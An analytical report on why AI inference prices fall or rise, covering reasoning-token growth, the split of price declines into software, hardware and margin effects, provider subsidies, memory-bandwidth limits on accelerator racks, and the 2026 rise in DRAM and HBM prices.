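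Ord estimated how well Sonnet 3.7 would have done if it had used only as many tokens as Sonnet 3.5. On MATH Level 5, a set of difficult competition problems, it would have scored 6 percentage points higher than the older model. Reasoning up to 30 times as long added another 28 points, or 82% of the total gain. Longer reasoning accounted for 63% of the gain on GPQA Diamond and 92% on another mathematics test. All three results compare the same two models, and Ord says companies could do the analysis far better with their own data.

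A developer can spread the cost of training over all the tasks customers run, but has to pay for inference on each one. If it spends an extra $10 million on training and customers run a billion tasks, the training adds 1 cent to the cost of each. With ten billion tasks, it adds a tenth of a cent. But if each task needs 30 times as many tokens, running more tasks doesn't reduce the number each one needs.

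Ord's later essay *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* applies the argument to agents. The evaluation organisation METR measures how long a software task can be, in hours of human work, before a model fails half the time. That length has grown exponentially for seven years, but Ord notes that METR's charts don't show the cost. Over the same period, the number of tokens generated per task grew about 100,000-fold. Ord puts the cost of GPT-5 at about $13 per hour of human work on 45-minute tasks, but $120 per hour on two-hour tasks. A two-hour task therefore costs the model's user about 25 times as much as a 45-minute task, although it takes a person less than three times as long.

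Using more tokens per task doesn't always mean worse value, because a bigger job should cost more. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes comparing the model's cost with what a person would charge. If a model does a $60 job for $6 and a $600 job for $60, it costs a tenth as much as a person both times, so its value hasn't declined. If the $600 job costs $300 instead, the model is worse value on that job. GPT-5 fails this test at the limit of its ability. A new model that could do the two-hour task at the old $13 an hour would pass, even though it used more tokens than on shorter tasks.

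### Denain's reply

Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, replied to Ord in February 2026. He agreed that harder tasks often need more steps and that each use can cost a lot at first, but disagreed about how long the cost stays high. Ord's analysis of METR's results included only models that were the best available when they were released, so it couldn't show how cheaply later models did the same work.

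Denain's main example comes from FrontierMath. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score at a low effort setting with about 5 million. Token use fell almost ninefold, but GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell threefold. A threefold fall in eight months is about fivefold a year, at the lower end of the five- to tenfold yearly decline that Denain considers typical. The number of tokens a given task needs can fall even while the best models use more and more tokens on harder problems.

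Ord estimated from OpenAI's charts that a developer needs 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much inference. If he is right, improving models through training would soon become too expensive, and further progress would depend on even longer reasoning. Denain considers the estimate weak because it relies on a few points from charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis, and better training methods can change the relationship.

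For a task that some model can already do, Denain has the stronger case, because Epoch AI's later estimate of a thirteenfold price drop includes the tokens used for reasoning. Ord's argument applies to buyers who always want the newest ability, since they pay a high opening price each time a more capable model comes out.

Denain gives the example of an AI that can perfectly reproduce the web interface of a complex economic model, initially for $50,000. If the cost falls tenfold a year, the job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If it falls fivefold a year, the job costs $10,000 after one year and $2,000 after two. Waiting one year would save $40,000 to $45,000, so buying immediately makes sense only if having the result a year earlier is worth more than that.

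## How much of the fall comes from software, hardware and thinner margins

A buyer who waits for lower prices is betting that the causes of last year's fall will continue. Better software gets more useful output from each chip, newer chips do more computation per dollar, and competition cuts margins. These causes can end at different times. A provider can cut its margin only until its price equals its costs, whereas engineers may go on improving chips and software for many years. Two forecasters who agree that prices fell fivefold last year should therefore expect different things next year if one attributes the fall to software and the other to a price war.

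### How Gundlach and colleagues separate the sources

Providers rarely publish what it costs them to run a model, so outsiders can't observe margins directly. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the effect of margins by comparing the whole market with open-weight models alone.

For each model, they took the number of tokens it used on a benchmark and multiplied it by the lowest price that any provider listed at the time. They dropped every model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score, and fitted this equation to the rest:

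**log(price of running the benchmark) = constant + a × log(share right ÷ share wrong) + b × years**

The second term holds performance fixed, so *b* is the yearly change in price at a constant score. The price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. The paper's headline range of five- to tenfold comes from these figures.

They then ran the same calculation on open-weight models only, since competition among sellers should keep those prices close to cost. The gap between the two results is the estimated effect of thinner margins. Finally, they divided the open-weight result by the yearly fall in hardware prices, which they put at 30%, or a factor of 1.43. They attributed the rest to software.

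| | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall, all models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Yearly fall, open-weight models | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Thinner margins (first row ÷ second row) | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Software (second row ÷ hardware) | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |

The first row is the product of the last three. On a logarithmic scale, software accounts for 70% of the fall on GPQA Diamond and 48% on AIME.

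The two benchmarks give similar estimates for software but different ones for margins. This is odd because a provider charges the same price per token for a science question as for a mathematics question, so a cut in its markup should lower both prices equally. The extra fall on AIME probably has another cause, such as closed developers getting better at mathematics faster than open-weight developers. If so, the method has counted some software progress as thinner margins.

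### How far to trust the threefold figure

The estimates rest on 35 price points for GPQA Diamond and 30 for AIME, and the 90% intervals for the software gain are wide, at 1.5- to 6.8-fold and 1.4- to 7.9-fold respectively. The estimates also depend on which models are included. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, the software gain shrank to 1.9-fold on AIME and disappeared on GPQA Diamond, where the estimate was 0.85-fold with an interval from 0.4 to 1.7. They suggest that many developers are aiming for something other than a cheap benchmark score, such as speed or a different skill. The threefold figure therefore describes what the most cost-efficient models achieved, and a buyer gets that gain only by switching to them.

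The hardware step contains a small error that has little effect on the result. It uses a 30% annual fall in cost, which is a factor of 1.43, but the 30% comes from a 2024 Epoch AI estimate of the annual improvement in performance per dollar, which is a factor of 1.30. With the lower factor, the software gain is about 3.5-fold on both benchmarks. With a newer hardware estimate of 1.49, it is 3.1-fold.

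The assumption about margins is harder to check. A markup on open-weight models distorts the estimate only if it changes, because a constant markup cancels out when we calculate a rate of change. If sellers cut their markup from 2 to 1.5 times cost over a year, the method would count the saving as a software gain, and the true software gain on GPQA Diamond would be 2.4-fold instead of 3.2-fold. Changes in accelerator rents cause a similar error, since the hardware adjustment uses purchase prices and many sellers rent their accelerators.

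In an earlier version of the work, posted on LessWrong, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues handled hardware differently. They collected the prices of old and new models at about the same time, in mid-2025, when providers would have been running all of them on current chips. This removes the hardware trend without having to divide it out. Open-weight token prices fell three- to fourfold a year by one method and about twelvefold by another, which tracked record-low prices within bands of scores. Neither estimate includes the extra tokens that reasoning models use. Threefold a year is a reasonable central estimate, but anything between 1.5-fold and 7-fold is consistent with the evidence.

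### Progress that came with higher spending

Rising benchmark scores are a poor measure of software progress because a developer can also raise a score by building a model that costs more to run. Gundlach and colleagues measured this effect by estimating how fast scores rose with and without adjusting for the price of running the benchmark.

On GPQA Diamond, the adjustment cut the rate of improvement by 48%. If the best models for the money answer half the questions correctly today, their successors would answer 79% correctly a year later at the unadjusted rate, but only 66% if buyers spent no more per question. The adjustment cut the rate by only 15% on AIME and 19% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs.

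This result is uncertain because adjusting for price made no difference in a sample restricted to the seven models that set record scores on GPQA Diamond. But that sample is small and its models became more expensive over time, so it is hard to separate the effect of time from the effect of price.

### Chips improve in jumps

Since 2023, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year, according to Epoch AI, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, and the cost of a given amount of computation falls by a third each year. Hardware alone would take almost six years to make AI ten times cheaper. On a logarithmic scale, it accounts for only about a sixth of a thirteenfold yearly fall in cost.

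An earlier study found slower improvement. In 2022, Epoch AI examined 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.5 years, a rise of about 32% a year. For the processors that AI researchers used most, it doubled every 2.1 years. This study counted each processor model once, while the newer one gives more weight to chips that sold well, so part of the apparent speed-up may come from the change in method.

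Hardware performance per dollar improves mainly when buyers move to a new generation of chips. An H100 bought at the end of 2025 gave only 25% more performance per dollar, after inflation, than one bought in early 2023. Between 2023 and mid-2024, when the H100 dominated sales, the average across chips sold improved by just 6% a year. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, whose GB300 offers 2.3 times the performance per dollar of an H100. Extrapolating from either period alone would have given a badly wrong estimate for the other.

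Chip prices include profit margins too. Google's TPU v6e gives 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100 in Epoch AI's data, but Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, whereas the H100's price includes NVIDIA's profit. An outside buyer would probably pay more for the TPU than Google does. Still, if competition forced NVIDIA to accept a thinner margin, performance per dollar would get a one-time boost without any improvement in the chips.

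All these figures describe a chip's peak speed. How much of that speed a provider can use depends heavily on software and on how quickly memory can supply the chip with data.

### What the software gains consist of

For each token a model generates, the chip has to read the parameters in use from memory and do an amount of arithmetic roughly proportional to their number. Gundlach and colleagues therefore divide the software gains into those that let a model reach the same quality with fewer parameters in use and those that make each parameter cheaper to run.

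**Training small models on the output of large ones.** Distillation works because a small model learns more from a large model's answers than from the same amount of ordinary text. If a model with 20 billion parameters can replace one with 200 billion, each token needs about a tenth of the computation. Developers also train small models on far more text than would minimize the training cost of reaching a given score. They pay for the extra training once and save on every later use. Distillation lowers the price only of abilities that a larger model already has, and only until the small model reaches the minimum size discussed earlier.

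**Using only part of the model.** A mixture-of-experts model contains many blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small routing component that picks a few of them for each token. Such a model might have 200 billion parameters but use only 20 billion at a time. Gundlach and colleagues found that in November 2025, open-weight models of this kind had many of the lowest prices for medium and high scores on GPQA Diamond. Models that use all their parameters for every token were cheapest at low scores, but stopped improving at around 60% correct. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that an expert must be a certain size to be useful, so dividing a small model gains nothing. They also warn that the mixture-of-experts models tended to be newer, and may owe some of their advantage to other improvements.

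**Lower numerical precision.** Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the data that the chip has to read, and many chips also calculate faster with lower-precision numbers. As precision falls, rounding errors eventually damage the answers. There is also a hard limit, because a provider that starts at 16 bits can halve the precision only four times before reaching a single bit, shrinking the data at most sixteenfold. Epoch AI's measure of chip performance multiplies the number of operations by their bit width, so a chip that does twice as many operations at half the precision gets the same score. The saving from lower precision therefore counts as a software gain, even though it often requires a chip designed for low-precision calculations.

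Better serving programs get more tokens from the same chip. When a chip reads a model's parameters to produce a token for one user, it can use the same reading to produce tokens for a hundred others, so serving programs group requests into batches. Newer programs use continuous batching, which starts a new request as soon as one in the batch finishes instead of waiting for the slowest. In speculative sampling, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, which is faster than generating them one by one when most of the drafts are right. These methods raise the share of a chip's capacity that does useful work, which can't exceed 100%. If a provider now gets 25% of a chip's peak speed, better serving can at most quadruple its output.

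Each of these techniques has a limit, and software progress at threefold a year has depended on engineers finding new ones as gains from the old ones shrank. In mid-2025, Gundlach and colleagues thought the known techniques could still produce further savings, because the price per parameter had fallen relatively little for the best open-weight models. They also found that input token prices had fallen almost twice as fast as output token prices. A model can process its input all at once but normally writes one token at a time. Designs that write many tokens in parallel, such as diffusion language models, might remove that limitation.

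### Could margins explain the fast early fall?

If margins stay constant, threefold software gains and 49% hardware gains together lower prices about 4.5-fold a year. Roodman and Bye found a similar rate, 4.7-fold, for performance levels that are two years old. This supports their suggestion that early premiums have largely gone by then and that the remaining fall comes from better technology.

The premiums can't easily explain all of the faster fall before that. On the path set out earlier, the price of a new performance level falls about 350-fold in its first two years. Technology improving 4.5-fold a year would account for a 20-fold fall, so the first provider's markup would have to start about 18 times as high as it ended to make up the difference. OpenAI's fivefold cut in the price of GPT-5.6 Luna shows that large markups exist, but a markup falling 18-fold is hard to believe. The savings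 from shrinking very large models probably account for much of the rest.

### Subscriptions and losses

Some prices may be below cost, so they could rise even as technology improves. Morales (2026), in *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall*, reported in June that a $200 ChatGPT subscription allows usage that could cost as much as $14,000 at OpenAI's list prices for tokens, 70 times the fee.

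That figure is a maximum, and list prices include a markup, so OpenAI's own cost would be lower. Most subscribers also use much less than they could. If one subscriber in a hundred used $14,000 worth of tokens and the others used $50 worth each, the average would be about $190, just under the fee. The provider could stop losing money on the heaviest user by setting a tighter limit, without affecting the other 99.

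Company accounts give a better idea of how much prices might have to rise. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). It spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from about $2.50 in the second quarter. The adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026, *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*). Including that pay would raise third-quarter spending to $2.35 per dollar of revenue.

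These losses don't prove that OpenAI sells tokens for less than they cost to produce, because its spending also covers research and training new models. If those and other overheads took more than 52% of the $20.9 billion, revenue covered the cost of serving customers. Heim's figure that about 60% of computing goes to research and development suggests that revenue may have covered that cost, although computing is only part of the spending.

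Anthropic was much closer to breaking even. Dina reported that it had revenue of almost $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter. A price rise of little more than 3% would have removed the loss if customers had kept buying the same amount. By the same calculation, OpenAI would have needed a rise of 109%, which is unrealistic because many customers would leave for Anthropic or an open-weight model. Investors could accept less research instead of higher prices.

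### What an end to subsidies would look like

If prices otherwise fall 4.5-fold a year, a 2.09-fold rise would set buyers back about six months. The table shows how the rise would appear in quarterly data for a price that starts at $1 and otherwise falls 47% a quarter, Epoch AI's average rate.

| Quarter | No change in subsidy | Subsidy ends in the third quarter | Subsidy fades over four quarters |
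|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 1 | 53 cents | 53 cents | 64 cents |
| 2 | 28 cents | 28 cents | 41 cents |
| 3 | 15 cents | 31 cents | 26 cents |
| 4 | 8 cents | 16 cents | 16 cents |

A sudden end is easy to recognise afterwards because the price rises once and then falls again at the old rate. A series that records only new lows would be flat in the third quarter. A gradual end is more likely to mislead a forecaster because the price falls by a steady 36% a quarter, as it would if technical progress had slowed.

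Prices for open-weight models can help distinguish these cases. Companies that sell other developers' open-weight models have no research losses to recover, so their prices should keep falling when OpenAI or Anthropic ends a subsidy. If open-weight prices start to fall more slowly or rise at the same time, the cause is more likely to be more expensive accelerator time or slower technical progress.

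### Will software keep improving at this rate?

Most evidence about the pace of software progress concerns training, specifically how much less computation developers need each year to build a model of a given ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) puts the gain at about sixfold a year. A sixfold gain in training doesn't make the finished model six times cheaper to run, because training computation depends on the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text, and developers usually increase the two together. A model with half the parameters needs about a quarter of the training computation. By this square-root rule, the sixfold gain makes the model only about 2.4 times smaller. Better serving and lower precision would have to add another 1.3-fold to reach the 3.2-fold software gain on GPQA Diamond, so the two estimates are fairly consistent.

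Estimates of how much software improves training efficiency vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that software makes training several times more efficient each year, possibly ten or more, but warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports a much lower figure from an experiment that trained small models using the public methods and public training data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient over the period, and better model designs 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, training became 44 times more efficient in six years, or about 1.9 times a year.

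Small experiments may miss much of the software progress, because some improvements help large models more. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts design makes a small training run 1.1 times more efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times more efficient. Experiments limited to public methods also miss whatever the leading companies keep secret. But if part of the gain appears only as training runs grow, a chip shortage that stopped them from growing would slow software progress too.

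Research itself also needs chips, since developers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this dependence, in which labour can come from people or from AI:

**speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45**

If AI quadrupled research labour while computing stayed the same, software progress would be 2.1 times as fast. If a chip shortage halved research computing while labour stayed the same, progress would slow by 27%, and a threefold yearly gain would become 2.2-fold. These results depend on assumed exponents, but they show why forecasters shouldn't treat software progress and chip supply as independent.

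The best evidence for an acceleration comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI published the prediction error of 13 models on a sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the error fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

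gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues instead that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the research accumulated over that time all at once, with much more computing power. Such a catch-up would not repeat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that the test sample was small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort comparisons with the oldest models.

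Even a real acceleration in pretraining might do little for prices. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining error hardly changed over the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the price of a given capability score fell very quickly. Other stages of training also contribute a great deal. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining error but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning. Outsiders also can't tell from pretraining error alone how large a model is or how much it costs to run.

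*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, includes the company's own pretraining curve, on which the error also falls over time. According to a passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. Progress on training runs of that size suggests that efficiency is still improving, although it doesn't show how fast.

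Software gains of about threefold a year therefore seem a fair assumption for the next year or two. Faster progress is possible, especially if AI takes over more of the research. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist expects breakthroughs in training methods could come in a burst as early as 2027. The table shows how long a tenfold fall in price would take at different rates of software progress, if margins stay constant and hardware keeps improving by 49% a year.

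| Yearly software gain | Yearly fall in price | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Sevenfold | 10-fold | 1 year |
| Threefold | 4.5-fold | 1.5 years |
| 1.5-fold | 2.2-fold | 2.9 years |
| None | 1.5-fold | 5.8 years |

If software stopped improving, prices could keep falling only as long as new generations of chips kept arriving. At the 6% annual improvement in chips seen between 2023 and mid-2024, a tenfold fall in prices would take about 40 years.

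## How memory limits what an accelerator can produce and adds to its price

New generations of chips make inference cheaper only if their memory keeps up with their processors. An accelerator stores the model's parameters in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor, and has to move them into the processor before it can calculate with them. Its memory bandwidth is the amount of data it can move each second. When bandwidth is too low, the processor sits idle while the buyer still pays for the hour. Memory also became several times more expensive during 2026. Memory therefore affects two terms of the identity, the number of tokens per accelerator-hour and the price of that hour.

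### Reading the input and writing the output

A model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes all the input tokens in parallel and saves intermediate results for each one in the key-value cache. In the second, called decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on everything before it, so the chip has to read the parameters and the whole cache again every time.

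When it reads the input, by contrast, it moves each parameter once and uses it on thousands of tokens. Computing speed therefore usually limits reading, and memory bandwidth usually limits writing. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) expresses this as a formula:

**time for a stage = the larger of (operations ÷ operations per second) and (bytes moved ÷ bytes per second)**

The formula takes the larger of the two times instead of their sum because a chip can calculate and move data simultaneously.

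### The output of one rack

Epoch AI applies the formula to Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi has 1 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. It runs on a rack of 72 connected NVIDIA GB200 chips. Each second, the chips together perform 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations and move 576 terabytes of data. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000.

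Each parameter in use requires two operations per token, so reading 8,000 tokens takes about 0.7 milliseconds of computing for each user. Attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones, adds about 0.2 milliseconds. Epoch AI rounds the total to 1 millisecond. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. The rack moves them once for the whole group of users, which takes 0.9 milliseconds.

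Writing 1,000 tokens means moving those 500 gigabytes 1,000 times, which takes 868 milliseconds however many users share the rack. Each user also has a cache, which takes up about 35 kilobytes per token and holds an average of 8,500 tokens. Reading it 1,000 times adds 0.5 milliseconds per user. The computation for this stage takes about 0.3 milliseconds per user.

| Stage | Computing time | Data-moving time |
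|---|---|---|
| Reading 8,000 tokens | 1 ms per user | 0.9 ms, plus almost nothing per user |
| Writing 1,000 tokens | 0.3 ms per user | 868 ms, plus 0.5 ms per user |

With 1,000 users, reading takes 1 second of computing and writing takes 1.37 seconds of moving data. If the rack did one after the other, it would produce about 420,000 output tokens a second. Providers instead read the next group's input while writing answers for the current one, so the processor is busy when it would otherwise wait for data. The total time is then the larger of 1.3 seconds of computing and 1.37 seconds of data movement, and output rises to about 730,000 tokens a second.

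With only 100 users sharing each transfer of the parameters, the rack would produce about 109,000 tokens a second. Above roughly 1,090 users, computing speed becomes the limit and output levels off at about 770,000 tokens a second, so adding more users only makes each of them wait longer.

Two figures in Epoch AI's derivation need correcting. It gives the computing time for writing as 0.3 milliseconds in one step and 0.5 in the next, but the formula gives 0.28. For its fuller model, which allows for attention calculations that don't overlap neatly, Epoch AI reports both 610,000 and 640,000 tokens a second for each GB200 rack. Only the lower figure fits its total of 36 billion tokens a second for all racks, which includes 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 of the newer GB300 racks, which compute 1.5 times as fast.

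### Real racks are slower

Chips rarely reach their advertised speeds, so Epoch AI compared its predictions with 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same core design. The runs come from InferenceX, a public benchmark run by the research company SemiAnalysis. The predictions matched the measurements best when they assumed that chips reach 65% of their peak computing speed and 30% of peak bandwidth, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds per token. Including these losses lowers the estimate to about 400,000 tokens a second for a GB200 rack.

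The low bandwidth figure partly reflects time spent sending data between chips, which the model doesn't treat separately. If the simplified version above uses these efficiencies, bandwidth remains the limit up to about 8,700 users instead of 1,090. Memory therefore limits real racks over a much wider range of user numbers than their specifications imply.

The estimate for a full rack is still an extrapolation, because the largest runs used far fewer than 72 chips. Before the adjustment, Epoch AI's model overestimated measured output fivefold on average. The error was smaller in runs with high output, which is some reason to trust the result for a busy rack.

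### What long inputs do to capacity and cost

Epoch AI then estimated how much text all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce if they ran only Kimi K2.6. These chips, about 3.4 million in total, accounted for roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. The table also shows the output per chip and the cost of that output, assuming each chip rents for $4 an hour.

| Input tokens per request | World output per second | Output per chip-hour | Cost per million output tokens |
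|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion tokens | 21 million tokens | $0.19 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion tokens | 6.3 million tokens | $0.64 |
| 128,000 | 500 million tokens | 0.5 million tokens | $7.68 |

The cost includes reading the input. The $4 hourly rent is only a round number. The much older H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in October 2026, and a newer chip should rent for more because it does more work. Each extra dollar of hourly rent adds about 5 cents per million output tokens with the shortest inputs and $1.92 with the longest.

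Much of the 40-fold difference in cost comes from the amount of input the model processes. With long inputs, it processes 129 tokens for every token it writes, compared with 9 for short ones. Each token also takes almost three times as much computation because attention relates it to many more earlier tokens. By the formula, a request with 128,000 input tokens needs about 60 milliseconds of computing, including 57 for the input.

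Computing is the main limit in Epoch AI's long-input case because the model processes all 128,000 tokens from scratch. Agents seldom require this, because they resend most of their history at each step and the provider can reuse the saved cache, as SemiAnalysis explains.

If 126,000 of the 128,000 tokens are already in the cache, computing time falls from 60 to about 4.5 milliseconds per request, but the chip still has to read the full cache for every token it writes, which takes 7.8 milliseconds at peak bandwidth. With Epoch AI's efficiency estimates, moving the data takes almost four times as long as computing. A GB200 rack would produce about 28,000 tokens a second, three times as many as without the saved cache, and a million output tokens would cost about $2.90 at $4 per chip-hour.

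A GB300 rack computes faster than a GB200 rack but would do no better on this job, because its memory bandwidth is the same. Its larger memory would help only by holding more caches. Each user's cache takes about 4.5 gigabytes, so a GB200 rack has room for about 2,850, but it can serve only about 800 users at 35 tokens a second each, the speed Epoch AI treats as the minimum acceptable. The remaining space can hold the caches of agents that have paused to wait for a tool.

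A forecaster should therefore ask how long a buyer's requests are and how much of each one repeats. If a company's agents start using ten times as much context, its cost per task can rise even while the price of computing falls.

### Ways to move less data

**Compressing the cache.** Kimi K2.6 uses multi-head latent attention, which stores a short summary of each token instead of full keys and values. A conventional design of the same shape would need a cache about 28 times larger. Reading that cache would take about 15 milliseconds per user instead of 0.5, and the rack could produce at most 68,000 tokens a second, even at peak bandwidth. Compression makes attention take three to four times as much computing during writing, but this is worthwhile because the processor would otherwise be idle for part of that stage.

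Speculative sampling, also called speculative decoding, lets a large model write several tokens per pass, so it moves its parameters less often. Epoch AI estimates that the method triples writing speed for a given number of users but raises total output only 1.6- to 2-fold. With 500 users, for example, a threefold saving would cut the time spent moving data from 1.12 seconds to 0.37, but computing would still take at least 0.65 seconds, so output could rise at most 1.7-fold. The method does not raise output on a rack that is already limited by computing.

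Quantization, which stores numbers in fewer bits, can shrink the cache as well as the parameters. Smaller parameters help most when the rack has few users, and a smaller cache helps most for agents with long contexts. *More Performance From Every Byte* (Elmeleegy, 2026), an article for NVIDIA, describes 4-bit formats for both. Epoch AI's estimate already assumes 4-bit parameters but an 8-bit cache, so only the cache can still easily be halved.

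Providers can also move the caches of paused agents out of HBM into ordinary memory or flash storage, and bring them back when work resumes. NVIDIA (2026) lists idle caches and duplicate copies of the parameters among the main sources of wasted HBM. A 72-chip rack can share one 500-gigabyte copy of Kimi, while nine separate eight-chip servers would need nine copies, or 4.5 terabytes.

Chipmakers could also build different chips for the two stages, since reading input needs fast processors and writing output needs fast memory. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that agents' needs vary so much that data centres should combine several kinds of processor and memory, and gives NVIDIA's Rubin CPX as an early example of specialisation. A chip that only reads input could use cheaper memory than HBM, leaving more HBM for the chips that write output.

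Elmeleegy reports NVIDIA's estimate that output per dollar on SemiAnalysis's agent benchmark rose by up to 30 times between its Blackwell Ultra and Vera Rubin systems, while HBM per chip grew about 3%. The 30-fold figure is a maximum, and a seller will choose the most favourable comparison. Vera Rubin also uses newer, faster HBM, which the 3% figure for capacity leaves out. Still, the comparison shows that output per dollar can grow much faster than memory per chip.

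### Measuring chips by the work they can do

Epoch AI's 49% estimate of yearly hardware progress counts only peak computing speed, so it misses gains from faster memory. NVIDIA's H200 has the same processor and peak computing speed as the H100, but SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists its memory bandwidth as 4.8 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. The H200 can therefore produce up to 43% more tokens when bandwidth is the limit.

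To capture such differences, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which adds memory and communication between chips to computing speed. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applied the index to chip sales and found that capacity for agents' work grew 4.6-fold, as mentioned at the start. That is about 1.8 times the growth in 8-bit computing speed.

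The result suggests that some of the progress Gundlach and colleagues credited to software came from better memory and faster connections. The correction would be smaller than 1.8-fold for their benchmarks, which use short questions. The 4.6-fold figure covers only one year, when buyers were switching to a new generation of chips.

Sales data also show bandwidth growing faster than computing speed. Epoch AI estimates that the total bandwidth of the HBM shipped with AI chips has grown 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year. In May, it estimated that computing speed was growing 3.4-fold a year and expected the slower of the two to determine the overall pace in the long run. On that view, engineers have been easing the limit memory imposes, as long as they can get enough of it.

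### Why HBM and ordinary memory compete

HBM and the ordinary working memory of computers are both kinds of DRAM, and Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make most of it. Micron said in 2024 that HBM3E, the generation then entering production, takes about three times as many silicon wafers as the same amount of DDR5, the standard memory for servers. When makers shift a wafer to HBM, the supply of ordinary memory therefore falls by about three times as much as the supply of HBM rises.

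Demand for DDR5 can also push up the price of HBM. In May 2025, NVIDIA became the first buyer to open talks with the three makers about HBM for 2026, according to *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025), by TrendForce, a market research company in Taiwan. Buyers had the stronger position then, and early prices for 2026 were low. Later that year, cloud companies rushed to stock up on DDR5 and its price jumped. TrendForce reported that HBM3E had cost four to five times as much as server DDR5, but expected it to cost one to two times as much by the end of 2026.

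Memory makers then had a reason to move production back to ordinary memory. I-Connect007's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* reports TrendForce's forecast that DDR5 would become more profitable than HBM3E from the first quarter of 2026. Accelerator companies would have to pay more for HBM to keep their supply. In June 2026, TrendForce predicted that HBM contract prices would be several times higher in 2027, according to a headline reposted in NewMaxx's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026). A shortage of ordinary server memory can therefore make accelerators more expensive even if HBM production goes to plan.

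### How far contract prices rose in 2026

Large buyers agree contract prices with memory makers, usually for a quarter at a time. The first sign of steeper price increases came in October 2025, when TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised its forecast for that quarter's increase in ordinary DRAM prices from 8–13% to 18–23%. Later increases were much larger. The table combines figures from several TrendForce notices. Its price level is calculated from the middle of each range, with the last quarter of 2025 set to 1.

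| Quarter | Increase | Price level |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2026 | 90–95% | 1.9 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | about 80% | 3.5 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | about 40% | 4.9 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 10–15% | 5.5 |
| First quarter of 2027 | 5–10% | 5.9 |
| Second quarter of 2027 | 3–8% | 6.2 |
| Third quarter of 2027 | 0–5% | 6.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2027 | 0–5% | 6.5 |

These figures are not equally reliable. The first is a forecast that Evertiq (2026) reported in February. The next two come from 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), in which TrendForce was relaying other reports. That article gives a fourth-quarter increase of about 20%, but TrendForce's own forecast was 10–15%, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). The 2027 forecasts come from EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth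 Quarter* (2026). We can safely say only that ordinary DRAM cost five to six times as much at the end of 2026 as a year before.

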